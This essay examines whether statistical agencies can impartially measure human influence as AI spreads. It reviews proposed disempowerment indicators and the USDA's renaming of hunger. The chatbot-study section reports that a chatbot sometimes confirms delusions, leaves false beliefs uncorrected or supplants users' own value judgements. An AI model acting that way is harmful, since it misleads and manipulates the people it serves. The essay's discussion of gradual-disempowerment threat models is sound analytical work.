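# Impartiality in official statistics and the measurement of human influence under AI

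## What impartiality and relevance require of official statistics

Official statistics are the figures that a government's statistical agencies produce under published rules of independence and method. They include the unemployment rate, the consumer price index, the census, and the count of deaths by cause. A statistical agency is a public body whose main task is to produce these figures. In many countries one national office produces most of them, but the United States divides the work among many agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

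Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence want indicators of human influence, meaning how far people's choices still determine what companies, cultures and states do as AI systems take over decisions. Disempowerment is a loss of that influence that is judged to be harmful. Statistical agencies have the surveys, legal powers and patience that such indicators would need, but two of their duties seem to conflict here. Relevance is the duty to produce statistics that meet users' real needs. Impartiality is the duty to compile and release statistics without favouring any party, policy or interest. If AI is changing who decides, relevance appears to require measuring that change. But the term "disempowerment" implies that the change is harmful, so an agency that published an index of it could look like a campaigner. How serious that problem is depends on what the rules on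 impartiality forbid, and they forbid less than the word "impartiality" suggests.

Agencies guard their reputation because few readers can check an official figure by recounting the population or interviewing the same households again, so readers have to trust the agency that produced it. Agencies also need the trust of people and firms, because they can't produce statistics unless people and firms share private information about incomes, health and business.

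Mario Palma, who has written a book on Mexico's statistical institute, argues in *Why is professional independence such a contentious issue?* (Statisticians React to the News, 2021) that governments have a conflict of interest over official statistics. The figures measure the results of government policy, so a government disappointed by them is tempted to alter or withhold them. Palma's examples include Argentina and Greece, which changed figures to make their economies look better. After Argentina's government took control of the price index in 2007, economists turned to private estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over its data.

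The National Academies, the scientific advisory body whose handbook *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* guides the American agencies, hold that agencies should inform policy makers but not promote policies or take partisan positions. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's list of the handbook's principles, the first is relevance to policy issues and society. American agencies are therefore supposed to produce statistics that bear on public controversies without taking sides.

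### The UN Fundamental Principles

The most widely accepted statement of these duties is a list of ten principles. The Conference of European Statisticians, a body of the heads of national statistical offices, first adopted them in 1991, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. Countries in central and eastern Europe were then moving away from planned economies, in which statistics had served the plan. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the list in 1992, and the UN Statistical Commission, where member states agree on statistical standards, adopted it globally in 1994. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2014 in the resolution *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*.

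Such a resolution does not bind states by itself, so the Principles take effect mainly through national law. The UN Statistics Division surveyed national offices in 2018, and 93 countries replied. Over 60 percent reported that their statistical law fully incorporated the Principles, and about 27 percent reported that it partly did (*Assessment survey of the implementation of the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, 2019).

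Principle 1 covers both relevance and impartiality. It requires agencies to compile statistics and make them available "on an impartial basis" if those statistics pass "the test of practical utility". Agencies therefore choose statistics for their usefulness, and the impartiality requirement applies to how they compile and release them. The principle does not require agencies to prefer subjects on which nobody disagrees, which would rule out unemployment, crime and migration.

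The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) web page *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which draws on the UN's implementation guidelines, defines relevance as the degree to which statistics meet the current and potential needs of users, including the public. Including potential needs gives an agency some room to start a series before many users ask for it, which matters when the value of the series lies in having an early baseline. In practice, agencies learn about needs by asking users, but they do not ask everyone. About three in five countries in the 2018 survey relied on user councils or similar groups for feedback. Where such a group existed, it nearly always included government employees (96 percent) and academic and professional associations (93 percent). Fewer than half of these countries reported members from trade unions or the general public. A proposal to measure how much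 say ordinary people keep would therefore have to persuade committees that often include no members of the general public.

Three other principles apply to any new indicator. One of them, Principle 2, leaves the methods for collecting, processing and presenting data to professional judgement. The CARICOM guidance extends this to concepts and definitions and gives the head of the agency final responsibility. A minister, or a research group that favours a particular index, may therefore request a topic, but neither can dictate how the agency defines it.

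Principle 4 entitles agencies to comment on the misinterpretation and misuse of statistics. When the subject is contested, they have to do this regularly. For example, an agency that reported a small fall in human influence would have to correct both a newspaper that called it a takeover by machines and a software company that cited the same table as proof that nothing had changed.

Under Principle 5, agencies choose their sources with regard to quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. No public register records who or what made each decision in a company, so measuring human influence would probably require new survey questions. An agency could reject these as too expensive without taking a position on AI.

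### Where an agency can lose its impartiality

Regional and national codes turn these principles into working rules. The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005 and now has 16 principles. Statistics Poland's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) places professional independence among its foundations. Britain revised its code in October 2025. In the United States, Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 set out four responsibilities in 2014: relevance and timeliness, credibility and accuracy, objectivity, and confidentiality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), usually known as the trust regulation, spells out the duties that follow from them. These codes overlap a great deal and differ most over the choice of topic.

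In the European Union, the choice of what to measure is openly political. The European Parliament and the member states set the main fields of work in a statistical programme. EU law then requires statisticians to develop, produce and disseminate the statistics neutrally and to treat all users equally. British producers have more discretion but must explain more of their decisions. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires them to ask users in academia, business, civil society and the media which questions matter most. They must also take a range of views before they start or stop a series, and explain where they cannot meet a need. The chief statistician or the department's head of profession must approve anything new.

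American agencies decide for themselves which products to publish, after consulting their parent department and, where the agency head thinks it appropriate, other users. The trust regulation adds a condition with no counterpart in Principle 1. Agencies must disseminate their products "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position or group interest", and must avoid even the appearance of undue influence. This rule does not prevent an agency from measuring human influence. But if an AI safety organisation had designed an index, lobbied for it and supplied the definition, the agency would struggle to show that the selection was its own.

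The choice of what to collect can breach impartiality even when the subject is ordinary. Palma cites the Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question to the 2020 US census as a case in which that choice served political interests. Citizenship is a common statistical topic, and the Census Bureau already asked about it every year in another survey. The problem was the reason for adding it to the census. The Supreme Court found in 2019 that the official rationale appeared contrived. The Bureau's own experts had advised that existing administrative records would give better data at lower cost, which is the kind of comparison agencies should make under Principle 5.

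Definitions can also reflect a preference. Under the international standard, people count as unemployed only if they have no work, have recently looked for it and could start soon. People who have given up looking are therefore left out, which suits any government in office. The definition can still be defended as impartial because statisticians from many countries agreed on it in advance and apply it whoever governs. British producers of official statistics must likewise base their methods on recognised good practice, scientific principles or professional consensus, and explain any departure. There is no such standard for measuring human influence. An agency would have to judge for itself whether a manager who approves four hundred software recommendations in a day has made any decisions, and both sides of the AI debate would scrutinise its answer.

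Question wording can do the same damage less visibly. "How worried are you that computers have taken decisions out of people's hands?" presupposes the loss it is meant to investigate. Asking "Who made the final decision on your application: a person, a computer program, both together, or don't you know?" avoids that assumption, but it covers much less, and a respondent may not know the true answer.

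The codes have strict and closely matching rules on the release of statistics. They require agencies to announce release dates in advance, give all users access at the same time, and keep ministers' statements out of the publication. In Britain the standard release time is 9:30 a.m. Countries do not always follow the equal-access rule they endorse. In the 2018 survey, 44 percent let government departments or policy makers see statistics before the public did.

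Commentary is the last point at which impartiality is at risk. The CARICOM guidance rules out policy-prescriptive statements in releases and press conferences, and the American regulation calls for a "policy neutral description of the data". An agency could report that the share of loan decisions made without human review had doubled, but not that banks ought to reverse the trend, and it would be wise to leave out the word "alarming". Still, the UK Statistics Authority tells producers to explain their key messages clearly and not to hold statistics back because they make uncomfortable reading.

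The British code also lets producers publish a series under the temporary label "official statistics in development" while they test it with users, so they can try out a new concept before adopting it into the agency's regular programme. They must still be confident that the figures offer real insight and, for sensitive topics, consider evidence on whether society finds the data collection acceptable. The code is new, so it is not yet clear how producers will use these rules. In 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* described the code's implementation as still at an early stage in some areas.

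### Value-laden concepts and mixed claims

A careful agency can correct bias in wording or timing, but value-laden concepts are harder to handle because they describe and evaluate at once. Calling a household poor, for example, describes its resources and also implies that it has less than it should. Well-being and disempowerment work in the same way. Careful questionnaire design cannot make any of these concepts purely descriptive, like height or rainfall.

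In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Data can refute it, but before anyone collects the data, someone has to decide whether well-being consists in pleasure, life satisfaction or something else, and that is partly a decision about what is good for people. "Automated hiring disempowers workers" is also a mixed claim.

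Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), distinguished characterizing something by a standard from appraising it as good or bad. A vet can apply a standard for red blood cells and find an animal anaemic without any view on whether anaemia is bad. Official statistics rely on this distinction all the time. Two statisticians who disagree about welfare policy can apply the same poverty line to the same survey and get the same count. The distinction helps less when somebody has to decide where to draw the line, because the reasons for putting it in one place or another are views about what people need. Alexandrova's mixed claims arise at that earlier step. She thinks science should keep them, since a science of well-being without any judgement about well-being would have lost its subject. She asks researchers to be open about the value judgements in their measures, to check whether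 people dispute them and, where they do, to consult those affected.

An agency can therefore measure a value-laden concept without breaching impartiality. The codes forbid favouring a party, a policy or an interest, but they do not require freedom from all values. Principle 1 itself appeals to democracy and to citizens' entitlement to information. Many judgements inside official statistics favour nobody. European agencies publish rates of avoidable mortality, for example, and the term implies that early death is bad, but no party argues otherwise. Where people do dispute the judgement, an agency can still publish its definition, fix it before the results are known and keep to it even when the results embarrass one side. It also helps if a parliament or a public consultation has settled the value question, so that statisticians do not have to.

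The argument has limits and applies less well to disempowerment than to poverty. A poverty rate can fall, but "disempowerment" means a harmful loss, so an index of it assumes both the direction of change and that the change is bad. Suppose that people hand their tax returns to software and are glad to be rid of them. An agency that measured disempowerment would have to decide whether this is harmful before counting it. Measuring human influence leaves more of that judgement open, because influence can rise or fall and may be good or bad to have in a given case.

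### Relabelling, narrowing and separating

Describing the subject as "human influence" rather than "disempowerment" is an example of neutral reframing, which statistical agencies have long practised. Neutral reframing takes three forms, each of which changes something different.

Relabelling an indicator changes its name but not what it measures. Birth statistics for England and Wales used to include a count of "illegitimate" children. After a legal reform in 1987, statisticians reported the same count as births outside marriage, which removed the condemnation.

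Narrowing replaces a concept with a smaller one that is easier to observe. For decades Statistics Canada published the number of people below its low-income cut-offs. In 1997 its head, Ivan Fellegi, insisted that these were not poverty lines, because defining poverty was up to society and its political process. Narrowing kept the agency out of that argument for a generation, but it also left Canada without an official count of people in poverty, which was what most readers of the tables wanted to know. The government chose an official poverty line in 2018, and the agency now reports how many people fall below it.

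Separating means publishing the facts and leaving users to judge whether they are good or bad. For example, tables of household income by tenth of the population show how unequal incomes are, without any judgement of how unequal they should be. The method works best when people already agree on which facts matter. Otherwise, choosing which facts to publish can reintroduce the judgement, and the American trust regulation governs that choice.

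### Political pressure since 2025

Chief statisticians have recently had strong reasons to be careful. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late survey replies arrive, but these revisions were unusually large. Within hours, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures had been rigged. In September, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual report on household food security.

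American law gives the commissioner of labor statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal. Under the CARICOM guidance this is a defect, because the law should state the reasons for ending an appointment and exclude any that compromise professional independence. The defect is common. In the UN Statistics Division's 2018 survey, 86 percent of countries had clear rules for appointing and dismissing the head of the statistical office, but the rules covered the reasons for dismissal in only 49 percent.

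The UN has responded to the general problem by creating a board that can advise a national office under pressure but cannot protect anyone's job. The Secretary-General proposed an independent advisory board on the Principles in a report for the Statistical Commission's 2024 session, which has the same title as the resolution, *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. After further negotiation, the United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2024), issued that December, described a "consultative" board. The Commission endorsed the board's creation in 2025 and its members in March 2026, as the UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) records. Two months later, the International Association for Official Statistics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) noted that political pressures "remain a challenge" and cited earlier attempts to manipulate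 or suppress data on the pandemic and climate change.

McEntarfer's dismissal suggests that neutral wording does not reliably protect an indicator. The number of people on company payrolls is about as settled and neutral a concept as official statistics contain, but this gave no protection once the figure displeased the president. A bland name may get a new series past the first objections, but it cannot make the results welcome. To start a series on human influence, the head of an agency would have to spend money and take political risks immediately, while most of the benefit would come years later, when there was a trend to read. The agency head therefore has a good reason to wait until a legislature asks for the series, or until the Statistical Commission has agreed on a definition that other countries use too.

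## Proposed measures of human influence over AI, and what in them reads as advocacy

Most proposals for measuring human influence come from people who expect it to shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the case for this view, known as gradual disempowerment, in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that economies, cultures and states respond to people partly through deliberate controls, such as votes and consumer choice, and partly because they need people, for example as workers and taxpayers. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A loss in one system can then cause losses in the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible and permanently disempower humanity.

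They also propose indicators that would show whether human influence is in fact declining.

### Companies, culture and the state

The economic indicators start from the labour share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, which many statistical agencies already publish. Kulveit and colleagues would add an AI share of GDP, separate from both labour and capital. That would be a large change to the national accounts, because the income an AI system earns now counts as profit of the company that owns it. A separate category would treat the system almost as if it had an income of its own.

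The proposed measures also include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people. Of these, the share of corporate decisions measures influence most directly, but it is hard to define. A retailer's software may set fifty thousand prices a night, while its board decides once a year whether to open shops abroad. Whether AI makes most of the retailer's major decisions depends on whether pricing counts as one major decision, fifty thousand or none.

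The proposed cultural indicators are how much widely consumed content was created mainly by AI, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and how the transmission of culture changes as AI spreads. The political indicators are the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy making and propaganda; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The complexity of legislation is a weak proxy for human influence, since tax codes ran to thousands of pages long before anyone drafted laws with AI. And if a legislature used AI to write its laws in plain English, the indicator would show a gain in human influence even if AI had also chosen the policies.

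Many of these indicators measure how much AI does, but heavy use of AI can empower people as well as disempower them, as the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* also measures how much AI does, showing indicators of its influence over economic, cultural and social systems beside a feed of recent news.

### Counting who can decide

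Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have tried to define human influence mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

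Take a hiring committee of five people that votes by majority. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, and all of them are human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could reduce the human part in such decisions:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** Fewer people decide. If the employer automates part of the work and cuts the committee to three, two people are enough to settle the matter.
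- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems gain decision power. If software takes two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human. People can then decide without the software only if all three of them agree.
- **Agenda control.** AI shapes the options. Five people still vote, but software has already cut forty applicants to four. A count of votes shows no change, yet the members can't hire any of the other thirty-six.

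In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of these, because people would not know about options they never saw.

The coalition counts do not by themselves show that anything is wrong. The minimal coalition would also shrink if the employer had cut the committee to save money. Even the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, could describe rule by a human dictator. The counts' main weakness is that they can miss a real loss of influence, since five people who approve whatever the software recommends still count as an all-human committee.

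Boudreaux also suggests plainer measures: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. These are closer to what a statistical agency could ask a company. They still need careful interpretation, since a low override rate may mean that staff have stopped thinking or that the advice is good. RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

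### Power among the groups that shape AI

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is instead about which people have power over others through AI. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It defines power as a relation between two actors in which one's wishes affect what the other does, in the direction the first wants. For each pair, the index would describe the first actor's resources, its means of using them, which parts of the other's behaviour it can affect, how much it changes the likelihood of that behaviour, and the cost to each side. For example, a technology company's money is a resource, paying for university research is a means of using it, and the topics academics choose to study are behaviour it can affect.

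The index is still a concept, with no published values. Kim and colleagues recommend that experts from all the groups choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until the results are stable. They advise against measuring power with a single number, because the dimensions of power may not be comparable.

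They say openly that they want to help hold powerful actors accountable and lay the groundwork for a more just AI ecosystem. They also conclude, before anyone has collected data for the index, that the biggest disparities are mostly between the technology sector and the other groups. That may well be true, but an agency that chose its indicators after announcing the result would struggle to defend the choice as impartial.

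Agencies sometimes publish composite measures, which combine several indicators into one. The *Guidelines on producing leading, composite and sentiment indicators* (2019), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set out a process for deciding whether to produce one, based on the principles of official statistics. Agencies can also publish measures of power. Kim and colleagues cite the Herfindahl–Hirschman index as a precedent. It measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. The US Census Bureau publishes the index for manufacturing industries and leaves competition authorities to decide how much concentration is too much.

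### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Only one of these proposals has produced figures on a large scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

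A transcript rarely reveals a user's deeper values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as those about technical work. A stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild potential for distorting beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe.

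According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations on each dimension. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 percent of those about software development.

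Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found these signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, for actions in 0.018 percent, and for value judgements in none. They regard the figures as lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

These figures are more precise than the ratings behind them. More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level unless the human chose "severe". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its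 users or in which users chose to leave a rating.

For an agency, the definition is a bigger obstacle than the accuracy of the ratings. Someone has to decide whether a value judgement is authentically the user's own, and people tend to answer such questions according to their politics. *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018), a review of the philosophy behind empowerment measures, describes an experiment in which American students read about a devout Christian who felt repressed homosexual impulses. Conservative students saw the man's true self in his Christian principles, while liberal students saw it in his impulses. A statistical agency could not choose between those answers and remain impartial.

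The study's definition of empowerment also leaves out much of what people mean by influence. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation, by understanding it and acting on their own values. As Gram and colleagues explain, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that such a definition could count a prisoner in an isolation cell as free. A country could therefore score well on this measure even if its citizens had no say in anything.

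Individual and collective influence can conflict. A law banning hospitals from using AI to make diagnoses would keep medicine under human control but take a choice away from patients who prefer the software. Gram and colleagues argue that researchers cannot settle such conflicts by averaging the two kinds of influence into one index. They recommend choosing one concept as the main measure, stating the values behind it, and using the alternatives to test how much the result depends on that choice.

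### How an agency's reviewer would judge them

The literature on these proposals contains no case of a statistical agency being offered such an indicator or refusing one. Agencies' consultation files may include such a case, but the proposals are mostly addressed to others. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards body, could include the make-up of decision-making coalitions in its work on AI risk. Kim and colleagues propose that a panel of experts measure and update their index. The lack of an official series therefore does not show that agencies are unwilling to produce one.

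If a researcher did submit one of these indicators, five features would make it look like advocacy: a name that presupposes harm, a direction of change marked as bad, a threshold, a definition that depends on a disputed forecast, and a campaign as its main user.

Names are the easiest of these to fix. "Disempowerment", "agency erosion" and "distortion" all imply a judgement before readers see a figure. The UK Statistics Authority's guidance on drafting statistical reports warns against much milder language, including "only" and "very few", because such terms reflect a value judgement. Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues list have neutral names, but they come from a paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and a minister who wanted to stop the series could quote that title against it.

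It is harder to keep a measure neutral when its scale includes a judgment about which results are good or bad. A statistical agency can report that AI created a larger share of popular music without saying whether this is good. But the scale that Sharma and colleagues use runs from none to severe, so the best possible result is the absence of harm. If Claude talks a user out of a false belief, the conversation scores "none", the same as one in which nothing was at stake. A measure of human influence would also need to record gains. In the RAND interview, for example, Boudreaux says he feels that his agency has grown with AI because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

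Thresholds need not be a problem if someone else sets them. Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. An agency could report how participation compared with a legal minimum, because the UK guidance lets statisticians present figures against a target as long as they do not endorse it or comment on whether it is appropriate. It would be much harder to report how close a country was to the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. No survey can measure the second condition, because it concerns the whole future.

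A disputed forecast can still be a good reason to collect data. Agencies may count the elderly because they expect the population to age, and the count remains correct if the forecast is wrong. Likewise, the share of corporate decisions that AI makes would be a sound statistic whether or not AI's role in them led to catastrophe. But a measure of the distance to an irreversible loss of control has no meaning unless such a point exists.

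The main user matters because agencies have to explain whom their statistics serve. The Government Statistical Service's *Writing about statistics*, guidance for British government statisticians, asks them to give neutral and impartial information about users and uses. *Tracking AI Influence* has a fairly neutral title, but its introduction warns that societies could end up functioning "no longer for human ends", and it links to websites that promote concern about gradual disempowerment. A reviewer would also want to hear from other potential users, such as competition authorities, trade unions, insurers and productivity economists. If these groups needed the figures too, the idea's origin would matter less.

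The table separates the indicators that a new name would rescue from those whose content is the problem.

| Indicator | Likely objection | Would a new name be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | None; many agencies publish it | No change needed |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Association with "disempowerment"; "major" is undefined | Yes, once the terms are defined |
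| Unsupervised AI spending | "Unsupervised" suggests negligence | Yes, once the terms are defined |
| AI share of widely consumed content | Association with "disempowerment" | Yes |
| AI's role in propaganda | Someone must decide what is propaganda | No |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Assumes a view of what voters ought to be able to change | No |
| Size and make-up of coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | The label "agency erosion" | Yes, though formal seats may hide rubber-stamping |
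| Distance to irreversible loss of agency | Depends on a disputed forecast | No |
| AI Power Disparity Index (Kim and colleagues) | Its stated aim is to hold powerful actors accountable | No; an agency would have to choose the indicators afresh |
| Disempowerment potential (Sharma and colleagues) | Requires judgements about authentic values; cannot record gains | No |

The usable indicators concern particular companies, products or committees, which an agency can sample. A statistician can write to a company's board, for example. The others mostly try to measure the condition of a whole society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what control over AI means at different scales, explains part of the difficulty. Humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, so control at that scale can only mean a collective capacity to set and change goals.

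### The comparison with unemployment and crime

Defenders of a disempowerment index can reply that agencies already measure harms under names that aren't neutral, such as "unemployment" and "crime". Nearly everyone wants both to fall, and campaigners often quote the figures. An agency that refused to measure disempowerment because the word sounds bad would be applying a rule it doesn't apply to its other statistics.

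This reply answers an objection based on the name alone. Measuring a concept that campaigners use can even weaken their claims. Carroll Wright, the head of Massachusetts's labour statistics bureau, counted the state's unemployed in 1878 partly because he thought popular claims about their number were exaggerated. An official count of decisions made by AI might likewise show that some claims about disempowerment are exaggerated.

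But disempowerment, unlike unemployment and crime, has no test for harm that is independent of the statistician's judgment. Statisticians class jobless people as unemployed largely by whether they look for work, which suggests that they want it. The conversation study has no equivalent test, and its ratings sometimes conflict with users' own, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They may have been misled, or they may have wanted someone else to decide. An agency that classed them as disempowered anyway would be claiming to know their interests better than they did.

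Statisticians can count burglaries without a theory of property because the legislature has defined the offence. Few laws specify which decisions people must keep for themselves. One exception is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with some exemptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency could count violations of that right much as it counts burglaries. The count would cover decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, but would leave out nearly everything that Kulveit and colleagues fear, such as a company letting AI set its strategy, which breaks no law.

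## Hunger in the United States, renamed food insecurity

For thirty years the US government surveyed households to find out how many had trouble affording food. Its reports at first described the worst-off households as suffering from hunger. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which published the reports, dropped the word "hunger" in 2006 and ended the series in 2025.

Hunger became a national political issue in the late 1960s, after senators toured the Mississippi Delta and CBS broadcast the documentary *Hunger in America*. The National Research Council's *Food Insecurity and Hunger in the United States* (2006) recounts that over the next two decades researchers and campaigners estimated hunger from medical data, poverty rates or the number of people seeking food aid, but never agreed on a definition. In 1984 a task force set up by President Reagan distinguished two meanings of the word.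 It found no evidence of widespread hunger in the clinical sense, meaning the physiological effect of going without adequate nutrition for a long time, except possibly among homeless people. It did not doubt that some Americans were hungry in the ordinary sense of being unable, even occasionally, to get enough food. But there was no official count of them, and the task force regretted that people were making unsubstantiated claims in its absence.

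An expert panel that met in 1989 preferred the term "food security", which development agencies already used abroad. The panel defined people as food secure if they can always get the food they need to be active and healthy. In its 1990 report, the panel suggested that the new term might let researchers and policymakers confront hunger "on a more objective basis". This first neutral reframing of hunger came five years before the first survey.

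Also in 1990, Congress passed the National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act. It had 47 cosponsors from both parties, and President George H. W. Bush signed it, according to *The Last U.S. Hunger Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The act required a ten-year plan for monitoring nutrition. Under that plan, officials were to recommend a standard way to measure "food insecurity" or "food insufficiency". At a conference in 1994, officials and researchers agreed that food insecurity was the most important concept to measure. Some participants wanted to keep hunger in the project too, "as a device for advocacy". The conference limited the measure to problems caused by a lack of money or other resources, and to what a household survey could capture.

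The Census Bureau first asked the questions in April 1995, as a supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. From 1998, the Economic Research Service, USDA's research and statistical agency, paid for the supplement and analysed the answers.

### How the survey sorted households

One adult answered for each household. Interviewers asked ten questions about the household and its adults, and eight more if children lived there. The questions ranged from worrying that food would run out to children going a whole day without eating. Each covered the previous twelve months and specified lack of money as the reason, which excluded dieting and voluntary fasts. To spare people unnecessary questions, interviewers skipped the series for households with incomes above 185 percent of the poverty line, unless the answer to a screening question suggested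 a problem.

The analysts then assigned each household to a category based on the number of conditions it reported. An answer of "yes", "often" or "sometimes" counted as one condition. Three follow-up questions covered how often people had skipped meals or gone a day without food, and each added another condition if this had happened in at least three months of the year.

| Conditions reported, no children | Conditions reported, with children | Label before 2006 | Label from 2006 |
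|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Food security | High food security |
| 1–2 | 1–2 | Food security | Marginal food security |
| 3–5 | 3–7 | Food insecurity without hunger | Low food security |
| 6–10 | 8–18 | Food insecurity with hunger | Very low food security |

A simple count of the conditions a household reports gives losing weight the same value as worrying about food. *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025), the last report in the series, explains the justification, which rests on the Rasch model from educational testing. The model assumes that each household has a single level of hardship, h, and each condition a level of severity, s. The probability that the household reports the condition is then 1/(1 + e^(s−h)), which is one half when h and s are equal and falls as s rises. If the model is right, the number of conditions a household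 reports contains all the information its answers give about h, so the count is enough to rank households.

A couple without children might report that they worried about running out of food, did run out, could not afford balanced meals, ate less than they felt they should, and skipped meals in four months of the year. These answers count as six conditions, because skipping meals counts once for happening and again for happening in at least three months. Before 2006, USDA would have classified the couple as having "food insecurity with hunger", even if they had answered "no" when asked whether they had ever been hungry and not eaten. It would have classified a respondent who did report going hungry, but only three other conditions, as having "food insecurity without hunger".

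### Why the 2006 panel advised against the word

USDA asked the National Academies to review the measure, and a panel of ten experts delivered its final report in 2006. *NAS releases report on food security and hunger measurement* (2006), a blog post from the day of publication, describes the report as partly a response to concerns from staff at the Office of Management and Budget. That office prepares the president's budget and oversees federal statistics, so their concerns could have been fiscal or technical, but the post does not specify which.

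The panel itself argued on technical grounds that food insecurity describes a household's access to food, whereas hunger is an individual experience. One adult's answers cannot establish whether everyone else in the household was hungry, and in some severely food-insecure households nobody is. The panel found four meanings of "hunger" in the literature: an appetite for food, the uneasy feeling of not having eaten for a while, the pain or weakness caused by a prolonged and involuntary lack of food, and that lack of food itself. It rejected the first two because everyone experiences them and the fourth because it was another name for food insecurity. That left pain or weakness, which the survey was not designed to measure.

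The panel also thought the label misled readers even when the rest of the text was accurate. It called hunger a "politically sensitive and evocative" label and noted that journalists and the public discuss such estimates almost entirely by their labels. Even a careful USDA report had a section titled "How often were people hungry in households that were food insecure with hunger", a question the survey could not answer.

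The National Research Council report recommended that USDA keep measuring food insecurity, look for better labels, and develop a separate measure of hunger based on individuals. In November 2006 the department introduced new labels but kept the same method, so the figures before and after the change are directly comparable, according to USDA's *Food Security in the U.S.* USDA's official history of the measure lists later technical studies but no national survey of individual hunger, so the department seems to have changed the labels without developing the separate measure.

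### The charge that the new words hid hunger

David Beckmann, president of the Christian anti-hunger group Bread for the World, called the change "a politically motivated resort to jargon" intended to reduce the scandal of hunger in America. Cho (2006) reported the dispute for Religion News Service in *'Low food security' masks hunger in U.S.* Beckmann argued that "hunger" moves people to act, while "very low food security" means nothing to them. Critics also objected that the report came out after the midterm elections of November 7 instead of in October, its usual month.

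The complaint about timing is hard to settle. USDA had published the previous four annual reports in October, but it published the next four in November, including two in years without a federal election. Agencies announce release dates in advance partly to prevent this kind of suspicion.

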